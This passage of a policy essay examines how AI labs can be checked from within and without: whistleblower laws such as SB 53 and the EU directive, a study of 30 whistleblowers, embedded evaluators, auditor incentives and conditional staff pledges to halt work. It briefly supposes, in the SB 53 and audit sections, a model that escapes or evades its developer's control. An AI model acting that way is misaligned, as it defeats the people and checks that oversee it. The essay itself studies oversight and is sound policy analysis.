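A worried employee can't halt a release, but she can try to tell someone who can. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the Right to Warn letter. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may take concerns to government agencies. Like Anthropic's reporting channel, it mainly covers violations of the law or company rules.

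Suppose a researcher learns that her company plans to let a new model design its successor with very little supervision. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan ends in disaster, but it is legal and the executives have followed the safety framework, so she has no violation to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives lab employees somewhat more protection. It covers an employee with reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Such risks include a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a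 report, and pass reports on to their directors at least quarterly, so a middle manager can't simply keep a warning from the directors, as NASA's managers kept one from their superiors before the Challenger launch.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on the training team may not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can investigate, but not a post on X. The researcher's 10% estimate may not count as a "specific" danger if she can't say how the model would escape. Even if the attorney general believes her, SB 53 gives him no power to stop a lawful project.

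European law is wider in one respect, because it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also covers contractors and former employees. But it concerns breaches of EU law, so it again doesn't protect someone who discloses a lawful plan, and it probably does little for somebody working in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's headquarters in London are also outside the EU.

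The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is the American bill that comes closest to filling the gap. It would protect the jobs of people who report crimes or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, but it would not require anyone to act on their reports. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year.

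Companies reasonably worry that an employee with a grudge or with a friend at a rival could steal a training method and claim to be acting on conscience. But reporting to a regulator in confidence doesn't make the method public. Federal law already protects people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected legal violation. If Congress extended this protection to reports of serious dangers, even when no law is broken, and named an expert body to receive them, employees could raise the largest concerns without giving rivals anything useful.

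### Thirty whistleblowers

There is more evidence on what happens to people who report wrongdoing in other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case and recorded 58 facts from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

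At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and the true number could be as high as 20, because the sources were unclear about three of them. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%.

Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to outsiders. This doesn't prove that internal channels usually fail, because the sample covers famous cases, and people don't become famous for reporting problems that their company quietly fixes. The focus on famous cases probably also explains why only four sought anonymity.

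At least 47% of them had been discouraged by social pressure, at least 43% by fear of retaliation, and at least 40% by doubt that anybody would act. These figures are minimums, since the sources often didn't mention what had held people back. They are similar to what Milliken and colleagues heard from ordinary office workers, which suggests that a law against dismissal deals with only part of the problem.

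Beri and Baker recommend financial rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, a well-staffed office and an advice service for people who aren't sure that what they have seen is a violation. Their cases support some of these recommendations better than others. Everyone in the sample spoke up successfully, so the cases can't show what would have persuaded people who kept quiet. Even a perfect random sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on the share who suffered retaliation.

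Money was a motive in eight cases, while at least 26 people seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so it is hard to know how many more people would have come forward for a reward. Beri and Baker therefore rely more on experiments, in which rewards make people more likely to report, and on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Experiments have had mixed results on whether rewards weaken moral motives.

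A reward of this kind would be small by the standards of an AI lab. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and offers no reward. If it paid 30% of the penalty, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for one violation. At that rate, the engineer who stands to lose $2.5 million in unvested shares would need a penalty of about $8.3 million to break even. She would earn nothing for reporting a lawful plan, since it would lead to no penalty.

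An office that pays for tips also needs enough staff to read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 employees handle these tips, which is at least about 500 tips each. An AI office would receive fewer, but its staff would have to be able to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and the labs pay people with that skill far more than a government does.

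### Evaluators inside the company

Whistleblowing depends on an employee noticing a problem and taking the risk of reporting it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose job is to look for problems from inside a company, with access to unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

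Mowshowitz found that Anthropic kept to this commitment in its October prospectus, but presented the rest of its pacing plan as something the whole industry had to do. A month later the company delayed its own pretraining anyway. As of early December, no embedded evaluator was publicly known to have delayed a model, though the arrangement was less than three months old.

These promises are voluntary, so a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again next year has a reason to soften her report. Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators, giving them fixed terms and guaranteeing their right to publish their conclusions.

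Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Korbak said that OpenAI fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Whoever was right, a company that lets evaluators in should put in writing what its staff may tell them. Without written rules, cautious employees will say as little as possible.

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks from outside evaluators. Someone who evaluates three labs in two years will know things that each lab would pay to learn about the others, and spies will want that information too. A lab could require her to work on its computers and to wait a while before working for a rival. She can usually explain why a model is unsafe without publishing how the company built it.

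An outsider in the room may also make a discussion less honest, as observers did in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment. An evaluator could reduce this problem by staying out of the meeting and reading the reviewers' written judgements afterwards, without giving their names to managers. Reviewers would still write more carefully if they knew a stranger would read the result.

Executives may doubt that outsiders are competent to judge. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked on them, and those who do tend to know one another. Christiano used to work at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic's trust, had co-led an expert group that advised California's governor on regulating frontier AI. But much of an evaluator's work doesn't require unusual insight, such as checking whether a test took place, whether the logs are complete and whether the published summary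 matches the results. Neither insiders nor outsiders have a record of correctly predicting what a superintelligent model would do, so insiders' experience is a weak reason to let them decide alone.

### Who pays the auditor

That expert group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended outside evaluation because the industry revealed so little about its safety practices and testing. It also noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Illinois has pursued mandatory audits in SB 315, and California has turned to a registry of auditors.

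A compulsory audit forces a company to let an auditor in, but the company can still look for an easy one. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $20 million from a lab over the next several years, and a failing report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. A failing report would then cost the firm $8 million on average. If it passes an unsafe lab, there might be a 10% chance that the truth comes out and costs the firm $30 million, an average loss of $3 million. A dishonest firm would pass the lab, and an honest one would be under pressure to find reasons to pass it.

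The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million a year from the company, roughly half of it for consulting. Both firms collapsed soon afterwards, so the threat of ruin doesn't always keep an auditor honest.

Changing who pays auditors can help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

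The result is encouraging, but an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time, and nobody can yet do that for the chance that a future model will escape control. Auditors of AI companies would have to be judged on simpler matters, such as whether they noticed a missing test.

A registry could copy the Indian arrangement if the state assigned auditors from the list and collected their fees from the labs. If each lab can choose its own auditor from the list, the registry will keep out unqualified auditors, but the rest will still compete to please the labs. Because there are only a few frontier labs, a specialist audit firm that loses one as a client may lose a large part of its income.

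The standard an auditor applies matters as much as the choice of auditor. If the law requires a company only to follow its own safety framework, the company can pass an audit by obeying weak rules, as Thiokol's managers might well have done.

### A pledge that waits for others

Employees can influence a lab without a board, a regulator or an auditor, because for now the lab can't build its next model without them. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants workers to use this leverage. Google's staff did something similar in 2018, when several thousand signed a letter against a military contract called Project Maven and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it was a tiny part of the company's business, whereas frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's.

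One researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model is easy to replace. If her company would fire her with probability 50%, and she has $2.5 million in unvested shares, refusing costs her $1.25 million on average. It would be much harder to fire 60 people from a team of 200. If the risk to each of them fell to 2%, the average cost to someone with the same shares would be $50,000. But somebody has to refuse first, while the risk is still high, and everyone would prefer to wait until many others have refused.

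A conditional pledge removes this difficulty. Each researcher promises to stop work on the model if at least 60 colleagues make the same promise, and a trusted outsider keeps the names secret until enough have signed. If only 40 sign, nobody stops work and the company never learns who they were. A researcher who would stop only after 59 others had, which Granovetter would call a threshold of 59, can therefore commit before she has seen anybody act.

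Cashman's model of conditional disclosure uses the same device, but his signatories only have to let their names appear. Stopping work is a much bigger promise, and people may break it. If one in five did, the organisers would need 75 signatures to expect about 60 refusals. The volunteer's dilemma also arises again, because a signatory who thinks the others can stop the project without her may quietly keep working.

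American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. The law generally excludes supervisors, and a court might decide that the risk of human extinction is not a working condition. The organisers would also need to keep the list somewhere the company's security team couldn't search.

Some people will object that a few dozen employees shouldn't be able to dictate a company's plans. Nobody elected them, they may be wrong, and staff can use the same power to push in the other direction, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A narrow pledge is easier to defend. Researchers might agree to stop work only if the company skips a safety review it has publicly promised, so they would be enforcing the company's own rules.

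The pledge could also depend on signatures from employees at several companies. A researcher at OpenAI who accepts the race argument could promise to stop only if enough people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised too. The pledge wouldn't work at a lab whose employees were afraid to sign, or at one whose models could already do most of the employees' work.
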